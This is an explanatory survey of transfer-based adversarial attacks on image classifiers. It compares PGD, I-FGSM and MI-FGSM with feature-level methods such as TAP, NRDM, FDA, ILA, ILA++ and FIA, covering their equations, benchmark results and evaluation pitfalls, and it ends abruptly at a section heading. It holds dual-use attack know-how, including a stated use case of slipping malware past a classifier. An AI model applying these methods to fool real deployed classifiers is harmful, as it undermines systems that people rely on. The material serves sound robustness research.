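# Feature-level and parameter-level attacks for transferable adversarial examples, compared with PGD

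## Transfer attacks, the PGD baseline and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the image classifier GoogLeNet misclassify an image by changing each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

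An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or training data. This is called transfer, and it matters because attackers rarely have the weights of the system they are attacking. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to make adversarial examples, fools the model it runs on almost every time but other models much less often. Two families of methods try to close that gap. Feature-level attacks target what a model computes in its inner layers. Parameter-level attacks change the weights of the model used to compute the example, or replace that model with many. Papers in both families report large gains over PGD, but these gains are hard to compare because the papers have often used different models, different limits on the change to the image and very different amounts of computation.

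### What the attacker knows

In a transfer attack, the attacker tries to fool a victim model whose weights they can't inspect by computing an adversarial image entirely on a surrogate model whose weights they can. They get no feedback from the victim while making the image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder because the victim must give a specific label that the attacker chose beforehand.

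Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, state the usual assumption that the attacker knows only the victim's training data, not its architecture, its weights, or how it resizes and crops input images. In most experiments, the surrogate and victim are both classifiers for ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, so they share the same labels and training images. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on models with hidden weights, found that research on attacks that don't query the victim has concentrated on this case of complete overlap. They found little work on what they consider a more realistic case, in which the attacker has plenty of data from a somewhat different source, and they cite evidence that success drops significantly without the overlap. Most published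 transfer rates therefore assume an attacker who has the victim's training data.

Query attacks relax a different restriction by letting the attacker submit trial images to the victim, observe the outputs and adjust. Their success depends on whether the victim returns only the predicted label, the confidence scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes. Suya and colleagues report that, for targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time, while attacks that receive every score almost always succeed. Query attacks also combine well with transfer attacks. Using four surrogates, Suya and colleagues first tried plain transfer, then ran Square Attack, a query method, on the images for which transfer had failed. This hybrid needed 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone, and both succeeded on every image.

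An attacker who can query the target model should probably do so. Pure transfer attacks suit cases where querying is impossible or would expose the attacker, such as when malware must get past a classifier on someone else's machine on the first attempt.

### From FGSM to MI-FGSM

The clean image is $x$, its true label is $y$, the surrogate model is $f$, and the classification loss is $\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$, which is low when the model gives the true label a high probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, and the attacker changes the image to raise it, moving no pixel by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Common budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, that is, 8 or 16 of the 255 steps between black and white.

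The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole budget at once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y))$$

The gradient has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. For a real network, the gradient at $x$ describes the loss well only near $x$, so the loss after a large step may be lower than a linear estimate.

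Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used the obvious remedy of taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. They called it the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y))\}$$

Clipping moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and used 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels.

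PGD uses the same update and clipping as I-FGSM, but starts from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) credits PGD to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues. The two attacks are nearly interchangeable for transfer, though PGD was slightly weaker in most of the combinations that Li and colleagues tried. Papers on transfer mostly use I-FGSM as their plain baseline.

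Momentum I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all gradients on the same scale before they are added to the total. The decay factor $\mu$ controls how quickly the influence of old gradients fades, and with $\mu = 0$ the method is I-FGSM. If a pixel's gradient changes sign from step to step, its contributions largely cancel, but if the sign stays the same, they build up a total that a single opposite step cannot easily reverse.

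### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested all these methods except PGD on one surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative methods. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each model misclassified. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to relate them.

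| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

Going from FGSM to I-FGSM doubles the attack's success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every victim model. FGSM examples fool VGG-16 more often than they fool the surrogate used to craft them. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) reports the same pattern, with a single step transferring better than four or more.

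Kurakin and colleagues observed this inverse relation ten years before the benchmark. They tentatively suggested, but did not test, that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of one network, much as a model can memorise its training set. Each new gradient is exact for the surrogate at the current point, but it partly reflects accidents of the surrogate's training that no other network shares. A ten-step attack uses such gradients ten times instead of once, so its perturbation ends up tuned to those accidents.

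A linear toy example shows how a perturbation can fool the surrogate but not the victim. Each model computes a weighted sum of an image's three pixels and answers correctly as long as the sum exceeds a threshold by some positive margin. The surrogate has weights (2, −0.3, 0.5), the victim has weights (1, 0.5, 1), and both have a margin of 0.2 on the clean image. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the attacker lowers the surrogate's margin the most by moving each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, such a step lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The surrogate's margin falls to −0.08, so it answers incorrectly. The same perturbation changes the victim's sum by −0.1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.15, which leaves a margin of 0.05, so the victim still answers correctly.

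An attacker who knew the victim's weights could lower its margin by 0.25 and fool it, so the victim is not generally more robust. The attack fails to transfer because of the second pixel. Changing this pixel in the direction that lowers the surrogate's margin raises the victim's, and the pixel has little effect on the surrogate.

| Perturbation | Surrogate's margin | Victim's margin |
|---|---|---|
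| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), the signed step against the surrogate | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The last row shows a perturbation that fools both models. Compared with the original signed step, it is weaker by 0.06 on the surrogate and stronger by 0.10 on the victim. The surrogate's gradient alone would not lead an attacker to it, but adding a second surrogate might. If the second surrogate's middle weight were above 0.3 and its other two weights were positive, averaging the two sets of weights would give three positive numbers and hence exactly this perturbation. The original signed step also fools the victim once the budget $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.133, which is consistent with the finding of Kurakin and colleagues that transfer rises with the budget.

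In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so ten small steps end where one large step ends, and the toy case cannot reproduce the loss of transfer from iterating. Researchers disagree about how closely real networks resemble a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights when trained for the same task. They found that when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, the linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured the regions within which a network is exactly linear. It found that images and their FGSM counterparts lay in different regions, and that the region changed more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one.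 The toy case is safest to use as an illustration of two models that disagree about some pixels. In a deep network the gradient also changes along the attack's path, which gives an iterative attack much more surrogate-specific detail to fit.

### Input augmentation, and the place of the two families

The least compute-intensive way to protect against this overfitting is to change the image at random before computing each gradient, as in data augmentation. A perturbation that works only at one exact pixel alignment then gains little from step to step. Gu and colleagues describe three widely used versions. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image by a random amount and pads it back to a fixed size, with some probability at each step. The translation-invariant method (TIM) looks for a perturbation that still works when the image is shifted, and approximates this with little extra computation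 by smoothing the gradient with a kernel. The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages gradients over copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on, so each step requires several gradient computations. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised success on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 71.0% and on ViT from 14.5% to 27.5%, but lowered it by about one point on the surrogate.

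The optimiser and the augmentations together form the back-end of an attack, which can use a gradient from any source. The other two things an attack can change are the loss and the surrogate model used to compute the gradient.

A feature-level attack changes the quantity that the attacker differentiates. It splits the surrogate at an inner layer into a first part $g$, which turns the image into features, and a second part $h$, which turns features into class scores, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The attack then either replaces the classification loss with an objective on $g(x^{adv})$, such as the distance between the features of the altered and clean images, or alters the features or the gradient as they pass through that layer. Suya and colleagues attribute this approach to an intuition that intermediate features are more generic than final outputs, so perturbations that disrupt them should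 transfer better.

The other is the surrogate. A parameter-level attack can keep the ordinary loss and compute it on different weights. It may retrain the surrogate before the attack, disturb the weights during it, or draw several sets of weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ and maximise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_k}(x^{adv}), y)$$

An ensemble attack has the same form but uses separately trained models, often with different architectures, instead of variants of one model. In the toy case, the ensemble includes the second surrogate, which determines the direction of the middle pixel's change.

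Published taxonomies divide these attacks differently. Li and colleagues put feature-level attacks under "gradient computation", together with methods that modify only the backward pass, and attacks that change weights under "substitute model training". Wang and colleagues use six categories, in which most feature-level attacks are "advanced objective functions" and parameter-level attacks are either "model-related" or "ensemble-based". LGV, which collects many models by training a single one further, is therefore substitute training in the first scheme and an ensemble attack in the second. The category a paper chooses for its method matters more than it should, because authors tend to compare their method with others in the same category.

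### Success rate, fooling rate and remaining accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the target class. This rate depends on which images are counted.

Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the victim. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example, whether or not it fools the surrogate. This choice can change which attack ranks higher. Kurakin and colleagues computed attacks on one copy of Inception v3 and applied them to a second copy, trained from a different random start. Among examples that fooled the first copy, 56% of the FGSM ones and 46% of the basic iterative ones also fooled the second. Over all examples, the second copy's error rates were nearly equal, at 52%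 for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack, because the iterative attack had fooled the first copy more often (78% of the time against 65%). The fooling rate suits an attacker who submits only the images that fool the surrogate, and the overall rate suits one who submits everything.

The overall error rate is flawed too, because it includes images that the victim would have misclassified without the attack. In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, a normally trained Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of clean images. Their least transferable attack, which targets the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, had a fooling rate of 13% between the two copies and an overall error rate of 32%, most of which was probably not due to the attack.

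Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using only images that every victim classifies correctly when clean. They report the victim's remaining accuracy on the adversarial versions, where lower means a stronger attack, partly because this makes it easier to add new victims later. For untargeted attacks on these images, the success rate is 100% minus the remaining accuracy, so when I-FGSM on ResNet-50 leaves nine victims with an average accuracy of 87.79%, its average success rate is 12.21%. Remaining accuracy is of little use for targeted attacks, because it falls when the victim predicts any wrong label, not only the target label.

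In the tables of Wang and colleagues, the average for these attacks covers thirteen models, five of them defended and one of them the surrogate. Including the surrogate raises I-FGSM's average from 21.7% to 27.7%.

### What must be equal

Two attacks are comparable when the following are the same for both, which is the sense of "matched conditions" from here on.

- The surrogate, down to its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that newer downloadable weights for the ResNet family come from stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so that "ResNet-50" can mean two surrogates of different difficulty.
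- The victims and their pre-processing. When Li and colleagues restored the victims' usual resizing and cropping, average accuracy under the same I-FGSM images rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Many earlier papers had left it out.
- The images, including the rule for dropping those that a victim already gets wrong, and the form in which the attacker saves them. Some studies feed the victim unrounded numbers that no ordinary image file could hold.
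- The perturbation budget and the way of measuring it.
- The back-end. A method that improves on bare I-FGSM may add nothing once momentum and augmentation are in place, if it was curing the same overfitting.
- The number of gradient computations.

Differences in computation are easy to miss because papers usually report iterations, and the number of gradients per iteration varies between attacks. Variance tuning, which averages gradients over random points near the current image, computes 20 gradients per iteration, so 100 iterations take 2,000 gradients, compared with 100 for I-FGSM. When Li and colleagues gave a simple random-noise baseline the same 20 gradients per iteration, it transferred better than variance tuning.

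Extra steps harm the transfer of plain I-FGSM but can help attacks with momentum and augmentation. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found that going from 10 to 50 iterations raised the success of these attacks on undefended models by 6.9% on average. A comparison at ten steps can therefore favour a method only because it converges faster.

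Suya and colleagues would go further and compare attacks at equal running time, since time is the resource an attacker uses up. In their targeted attacks on the network DenseNet201, a method that combines momentum with DIM did slightly worse than a rival after 100 iterations each. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch. They also warn against stopping an attack once it fools the surrogate, because success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the victim was still low and kept rising long afterwards.

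Running time depends on hardware and code quality, so a count of gradients is easier to reproduce. But that count leaves out the surrogate retraining that many parameter-level attacks do before computing any adversarial examples. An attacker retrains the surrogate once and can then use it on any number of images, so how much weight the retraining should get depends on how many images there are to attack.

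## The Intermediate Level Attack: enlarging a change in the features

The early feature-level attacks, from 2018 and 2019, pushed the surrogate's inner features away from their values on the clean image. Their losses measured how far the features moved but did little to specify the direction. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), from the same period, starts with the direction in which an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM moves the features, then moves them as far as it can in that direction.

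### TAP, NRDM and FDA

Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2018 conference paper, kept the classification loss and added two terms to it. Their attack, TAP, maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x^{adv}), y) + \lambda \sum_{d} \|T(g_d(x^{adv})) - T(g_d(x))\|_2 + \eta \sum_i |R_i(x^{adv} - x)|$$

$g_d(x)$ stands for the features at layer $d$. The function $T$ replaces each feature with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign, so that a few large features don't dominate the distance. $R$ averages the perturbation over small patches of pixels, which makes the last term large when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues added the distance because the gradient of the classification loss can become extremely small as it propagates back through a deep network, and an inner layer is closer to the pixels. They added the smoothness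 term because convolutions tend to average out fine-grained noise.

With a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as surrogate, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% for I-FGSM and 47.3% for MI-FGSM. Zhou and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that the distance term accounted for most of the gain against ordinary victims, while the smoothness term helped mainly against victims trained on adversarial examples. The gain also depended on the surrogate. With Inception-ResNet-v2, TAP and MI-FGSM both reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 33.2%, and with VGG-16, TAP was no better than I-FGSM. VGG-16 has few layers, and its gradients were already several orders of magnitude larger than those of the deeper networks, so TAP had little to improve.

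In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) dropped the classification loss and instead maximised $\|g(x^{adv}) - g(x)\|_2$ at a single layer of VGG-16. They called this the neural representation distortion method (NRDM). They had noticed that the longer I-FGSM runs, the less it distorts the surrogate's features and the worse it transfers, while MI-FGSM maintains the distortion. NRDM needs no labels, so it also works on models that don't classify whole images. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, it cut the mean average precision of the object detector RetinaNet from 53.78% to 5.16%.

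NRDM also did well against classifiers. It left Inception-v3 with 5.1% accuracy, compared with 16.9% for MI-FGSM from the same surrogate. It beat MI-FGSM on four of five ordinary victims, but on only one of three adversarially trained ones. NRDM ran for 100 iterations and MI-FGSM for ten, but Naseer and colleagues found that MI-FGSM had reached full strength by ten. The method also seems to need a VGG surrogate, which is a more serious limitation. Naseer and colleagues report that Inception and ResNet models don't allow enough distortion within the budget.

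These two papers also show how much a reported gain depends on the baseline. Both ran I-FGSM from VGG-16 against Inception-v3 with a budget of 16/255, on images from the same 2017 competition. Zhou and colleagues measured a remaining accuracy of 24.2%, while Naseer and colleagues measured 69.4%. TAP's 23.9% is only 0.3 points below the first figure but 45.5 points below the second, and the table in the NRDM paper lists it next to the second.

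The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) of Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, uses something other than a distance. At each position in a layer, it compares the clean image's activations with their mean across channels. It then strengthens the activations that were below the mean and weakens those that were above it. If $z_j$ is an activation on the adversarial image, $a_j$ the same activation on the clean image and $C_j$ the mean at its position, the objective for one layer is

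$$\log \|\{z_j : a_j < C_j\}\|_2 - \log \|\{z_j : a_j > C_j\}\|_2$$

and the attack maximises the sum over all layers that follow a non-linearity. The idea is that strong activations support the current label. Ganeshan and colleagues concede that this isn't true of all of them but found it a usable approximation.

Ganeshan and colleagues' main classification experiments attack the surrogate itself, so they provide little evidence about transfer between architectures. In the closest test, the attack transferred strongly, but the target was closely related to the surrogate. They computed the attack on Inception-v3 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on an image captioner that other researchers had built by fine-tuning that network. The captioner's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 103.21 to 4.90, compared with 47.95 under PGD.

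### What distance leaves open

A pure distance loss such as NRDM's gives an attack no initial direction, because the distance is at its minimum, zero, on the clean image. NRDM therefore adds random noise to the image before computing the first gradient.

The problem continues after the first step. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the features change by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the squared distance is then about $2J^\top J\delta$, which depends only on the current perturbation and how sensitive the features are, not on the label or the layers above. The attack therefore amplifies whatever part of the noise moves the features most, whether or not that pushes the image towards another class. In this approximation, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ also get the same score, although one may make the surrogate more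 confident in the correct answer and the other less.

NRDM's results show that a large enough distortion can fool a victim model anyway. TAP avoids part of the problem by keeping the classification loss, which alone determines its first step. Still, an existing attack provides a better direction than noise, because even an attack that transfers poorly transfers far better than a random perturbation of the same size.

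### How ILA works

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) presented a first version of ILA in the same month that NRDM was published. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack more fully.

1. Run a baseline attack, for example ten steps of I-FGSM, to get an adversarial image $x'$.
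2. Choose an inner layer of the surrogate and record the change that the baseline made there, $d = g(x') - g(x)$. This is the guide.
3. Return to the clean image and search for a new adversarial image $x''$ whose own feature change projects as far as possible onto the guide.

The third step maximises the dot product

$$d \cdot (g(x'') - g(x))$$

with the usual signed steps and clipping. Strictly, the length of the projection is this number divided by the length of $d$, but $d$ is fixed, so the division makes no difference. Unlike the distance, this objective has a useful gradient on the clean image, $J^\top d$, and a perturbation no longer scores the same as its opposite.

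Huang and colleagues use the baseline's direction as a guide, but are willing to depart from it somewhat for a larger change in the features. This trade is not possible in pixel space, because the budget fixes the size of the perturbation there. At an inner layer, two perturbations that both use the full budget can change the features by very different amounts. The attacker can therefore make the change in the features much larger without making the perturbation more visible.

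Suppose that a layer has only two features and the baseline changed them by (3, 4), a change of length 5. A new change of (6, 8) scores 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, while one of (10, 0) scores 30. Both have length 10, so a distance loss would rank them equally. But a large enough change can score higher despite a poor direction, as (20, 0) does in the table.

| New change | Length | Cosine with the guide | Projection score | Flexible score |
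|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 50 | 2β + 1 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 2β + 0.6 |
| (20, 0) | 20 | 0.6 | 60 | 4β + 0.6 |
| (−6, −8) | 10 | −1 | −50 | 2β − 1 |

The last column belongs to a second version of the loss, which separates size from direction. With $d'' = g(x'') - g(x)$, this flexible loss has the attacker maximise

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\|d''\|_2}{\|d\|_2} + \frac{d'' \cdot d}{\|d''\|_2 \, \|d\|_2}$$

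The first term is the new change's length relative to the guide's, and the second is the cosine of the angle between them. The weight $\beta$ sets how much length counts relative to direction. Below 0.2, the attacker prefers (6, 8) to (20, 0), and above 0.2 the preference reverses. On three victim models, the best flexible attack lowered accuracy by only 1.1 or 1.2 points more than the best projection attack, and the best $\beta$ differed from model to model. Huang and colleagues recommend the projection loss because it works without tuning, and "ILA" in most later work refers to this version.

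### What ILA gained in 2019

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and four networks, each used as both surrogate and victim. The budget was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 4/255. Huang and colleagues compared 20 iterations of the baseline with ten iterations of the baseline followed by ten of ILA, so both attacks computed the same number of gradients. The table shows the victims' accuracy on the adversarial examples with ResNet18 as the surrogate. All the networks were about 95% accurate on clean images.

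| Attack | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 44.4 | 45.8 | 58.6 |
| I-FGSM, then ILA | 27.5 | 27.7 | 35.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.8 | 35.1 | 45.1 |
| MI-FGSM, then ILA | 30.6 | 30.4 | 37.7 |

ILA improved on I-FGSM by 17 to 23 points but on MI-FGSM by only 3 to 7, apparently because momentum also corrects much of what ILA corrects in I-FGSM. Momentum even made the guide worse, since ILA did better against every victim after plain I-FGSM than after MI-FGSM. ILA transferred better than I-FGSM but was less effective on the surrogate, where accuracy after the attack rose from 3.3% under I-FGSM to 7.6% under ILA.

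On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues applied ILA to stronger baselines, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.06, about 15/255. Adding ILA after TAP lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3%. They rebuilt TAP because its code was not public, but their 21.5% is close to the 22.1% that Zhou and colleagues had published. Adding ILA after DIM, which randomly resizes the image, lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7%. In all of these tests, ILA's own search used plain signed steps. The 2023 and 2026 benchmarks address how ILA performs with a stronger back-end.

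### Choosing the layer

ILA with the projection loss adds one important setting, the layer. On CIFAR-10, it beat I-FGSM at every inner layer that Huang and colleagues tried, though the margin varied widely between layers. Attackers can't test the candidate layers on the victim, so they have to choose one using only the surrogate.

The rule for choosing a layer uses the ratio $\|d''\|_2 / \|d\|_2$, the size of ILA's feature change relative to the baseline's. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and computes this ratio at every layer of the surrogate. Targeting a suitable layer produces a peak in the ratio, and the attacker chooses the latest target layer that still produces one. For ResNet18, this was the third of its four groups of blocks.

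With I-FGSM as the baseline, the rule selected the best layer for every victim when the surrogate was ResNet18, SENet18 or DenseNet121. With GoogLeNet it selected a layer much deeper than the best one, but the results were at most 1.3 points worse. Four small networks on one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule, though Huang and colleagues also tried to explain why the best layer should be near the end of the network but not the last one.

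A perturbation that fooled all four networks served as an estimate of the best direction for transfer. The angle between its feature change and I-FGSM's shrank with depth, so I-FGSM's feature change is a more reliable guide in later layers. Using the perturbation that fooled all four networks as the guide instead improved ILA a lot in the early layers and only a little in the late ones, as expected. Later layers also have fewer non-linearities after them, so a single fixed direction better describes how to change the surrogate's prediction.

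In the last few layers, that summary fits the surrogate too closely. A direction that exactly suits one network's final linear layer may be wrong for the boundary that many networks would agree on. To test this, Huang and colleagues inserted three extra linear layers near the end of ResNet18, and made one variant with activations after these layers and one without. ILA's transfer fell more slowly with depth in the variant with activations. This is consistent with their explanation, but the variants are separate networks and differ in more than linearity.

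### ILA++: fitting the direction by regression

ILA keeps only the end point of the baseline attack and discards the steps that led there. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, used all of them. Their method, which later papers call ILA++, records two things at each step $t$ of the baseline, the feature change $h_t - h_0$ and the classification loss $l_t$. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the loss from the feature change:

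$$\min_w \sum_{t=0}^{p} \left(w \cdot (h_t - h_0) - l_t\right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, in which the second term keeps the weights $w$ small. That term is necessary because a layer has many thousands of features and the baseline supplies only about ten data points. The attack then proceeds as in ILA, with $w$ replacing $d$ as the guide.

If the feature changes are the rows of a matrix $H$ and the losses are the entries of a vector $r$, the solution is $w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top r$. As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero but its direction approaches that of $H^\top r$, and only the direction affects the attack. Li, Guo and Chen used this limit in their main experiments because it needs no matrix inversion and barely lowers the success rate. The guide is then the sum of the baseline's feature changes, each multiplied by the loss at that step. In the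 two-feature example, if I-FGSM passed through (2, 0) with a loss of 1 and ended at (3, 4) with a loss of 3, the new guide is 1 × (2, 0) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 12), which gives the first feature more relative weight than the end point alone did. If the sum includes only the end point, the method reduces to ILA. Li, Guo and Chen's published version also scales every feature change to length 1 before the fit, which made a difference of about a quarter of a point in the one comparison they report.

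The earlier steps may be more useful because they have had less time to overfit to the surrogate. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, Li, Guo and Chen varied the number of I-FGSM steps used to produce the guide. ILA transferred best with a guide from about ten steps and got worse with longer runs, even though the I-FGSM images themselves transferred better the longer the attack ran.

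The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten victim models, and 5,000 images that the victims classified correctly before perturbation. Both ILA and ILA++ ran for 100 iterations at the layer that ILA's rule selected. The table gives average success rates with a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255.

| Baseline | Alone | With ILA | With ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25 | 56.45 | 60.42 |
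| PGD | 29.01 | 57.64 | 60.79 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85 | 54.36 | 57.54 |
| TAP | 42.88 | 62.93 | 64.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from ILA, which adds about 20 to 31 points, while the regression adds another 1 to 4. The baselines also end up much closer together than they started. MI-FGSM is well ahead of I-FGSM and PGD on its own, but it is again the least effective guide. Combining the steps of I-FGSM and PGD in one regression raised the average to 62.82%, higher than with either alone.

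On CIFAR-100, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and the same budget, the averages over four victim models were 43.11% for I-FGSM, 77.49% with ILA and 79.38% with ILA++. The regression matters less as the budget grows. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.1, ILA reached 94.89% and ILA++ reached 95.08%.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, repeated the ImageNet comparison at the now standard budgets. At 16/255, the average success rate was 48.35% for I-FGSM, 87.45% for ILA and 88.57% for ILA++. At 4/255, the rates were 11.70%, 27.32% and 30.59%. They also tried replacing ridge regression with other kinds. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors, gained at most a point. ElasticNet, which sets many weights to zero, lost 8 to 13 points, perhaps because the useful direction is spread over many features.

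Li, Guo and Chen attribute the advantage of ILA++ over ILA to the larger change it made in the surrogate's features, since its classification loss on the surrogate was slightly lower. Li, Guo, Chen and a fourth author later put more weight on the direction of the change, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023). Their surrogate was a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, and their victim was a second VGG-19 with identical layers up to the attacked one. They compared feature changes of various sizes and directions. Among changes with about the same projection onto the guide, those that strayed further from its direction raised the victim's loss less.

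ILA's feature change had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the guide, and it damaged the victim model less than smaller changes that pointed exactly along the guide. Real victims don't share layers with the surrogate, so the effect may differ in size on them. There may also be no perturbation within the pixel budget that produces a feature change exactly along the guide. The objection that the search strays from the guide also applies to ILA++, because improving the guide doesn't prevent this.

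## Feature importance attacks: FIA, NAA and their successors

ILA derives its guide from an earlier attack, so the guide retains some of that attack's overfitting to the surrogate. Feature importance attacks derive theirs from the clean image. They estimate how much each feature contributes to the correct class's score, then suppress the features that raise that score and amplify those that lower it.

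*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo et al., 2021) introduced the first of these attacks, FIA. Its premise is that networks trained for the same task all learn to detect the parts of an object that identify it. Each network also learns other patterns in its training images that improve accuracy, including some too faint for a person to see, and these differ between networks. An attack that distorts every feature alike, as NRDM does, uses part of its perturbation budget on features that only the surrogate uses. The attacker therefore has to separate the shared features from the surrogate-specific ones using only the surrogate.

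### FIA: weights from masked copies

FIA uses random masking to make this separation.

1. Make $N$ copies of the clean image and, in each, set every pixel to zero with probability $p_d$.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the features at one inner layer.
3. Add up the gradients and scale the sum to length 1. This gives one weight $\Delta_j$ per feature.
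4. Run MI-FGSM from the clean image to minimise $\sum_j \Delta_j \, g_j(x^{adv})$, with the weights held fixed.

Masking disturbs fine detail but preserves shapes and general texture. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect the gradients of object features to stay fairly consistent across the masked copies, while those of surrogate-specific features vary and largely cancel when the gradients are summed.

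Suppose a layer has three channels with activations 4, 3 and 1. The table shows each activation multiplied separately by two candidate weights: the gradient from a single image and the average gradient over masked copies of that image (before scaling).

| Channel | Activation | Single gradient | Product | Averaged gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
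| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the single gradient, the attack mainly targets channel 2, because lowering it by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9. But if channel 2's gradients on three masked copies are 0.9, −0.6 and 0, they average only 0.1. Channel 1's gradients of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 average 0.8, so it becomes the main target. FDA, which uses only activations, would lower channels 1 and 2 because both exceed the mean of 2.67, and raise channel 3.

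FIA's loss has the same form as ILA's. The clean image's features are constant, so minimising the weighted sum is the same as maximising the projection of the feature change onto $-\Delta$. The two attacks differ in how they obtain the guide direction.

### What FIA gained

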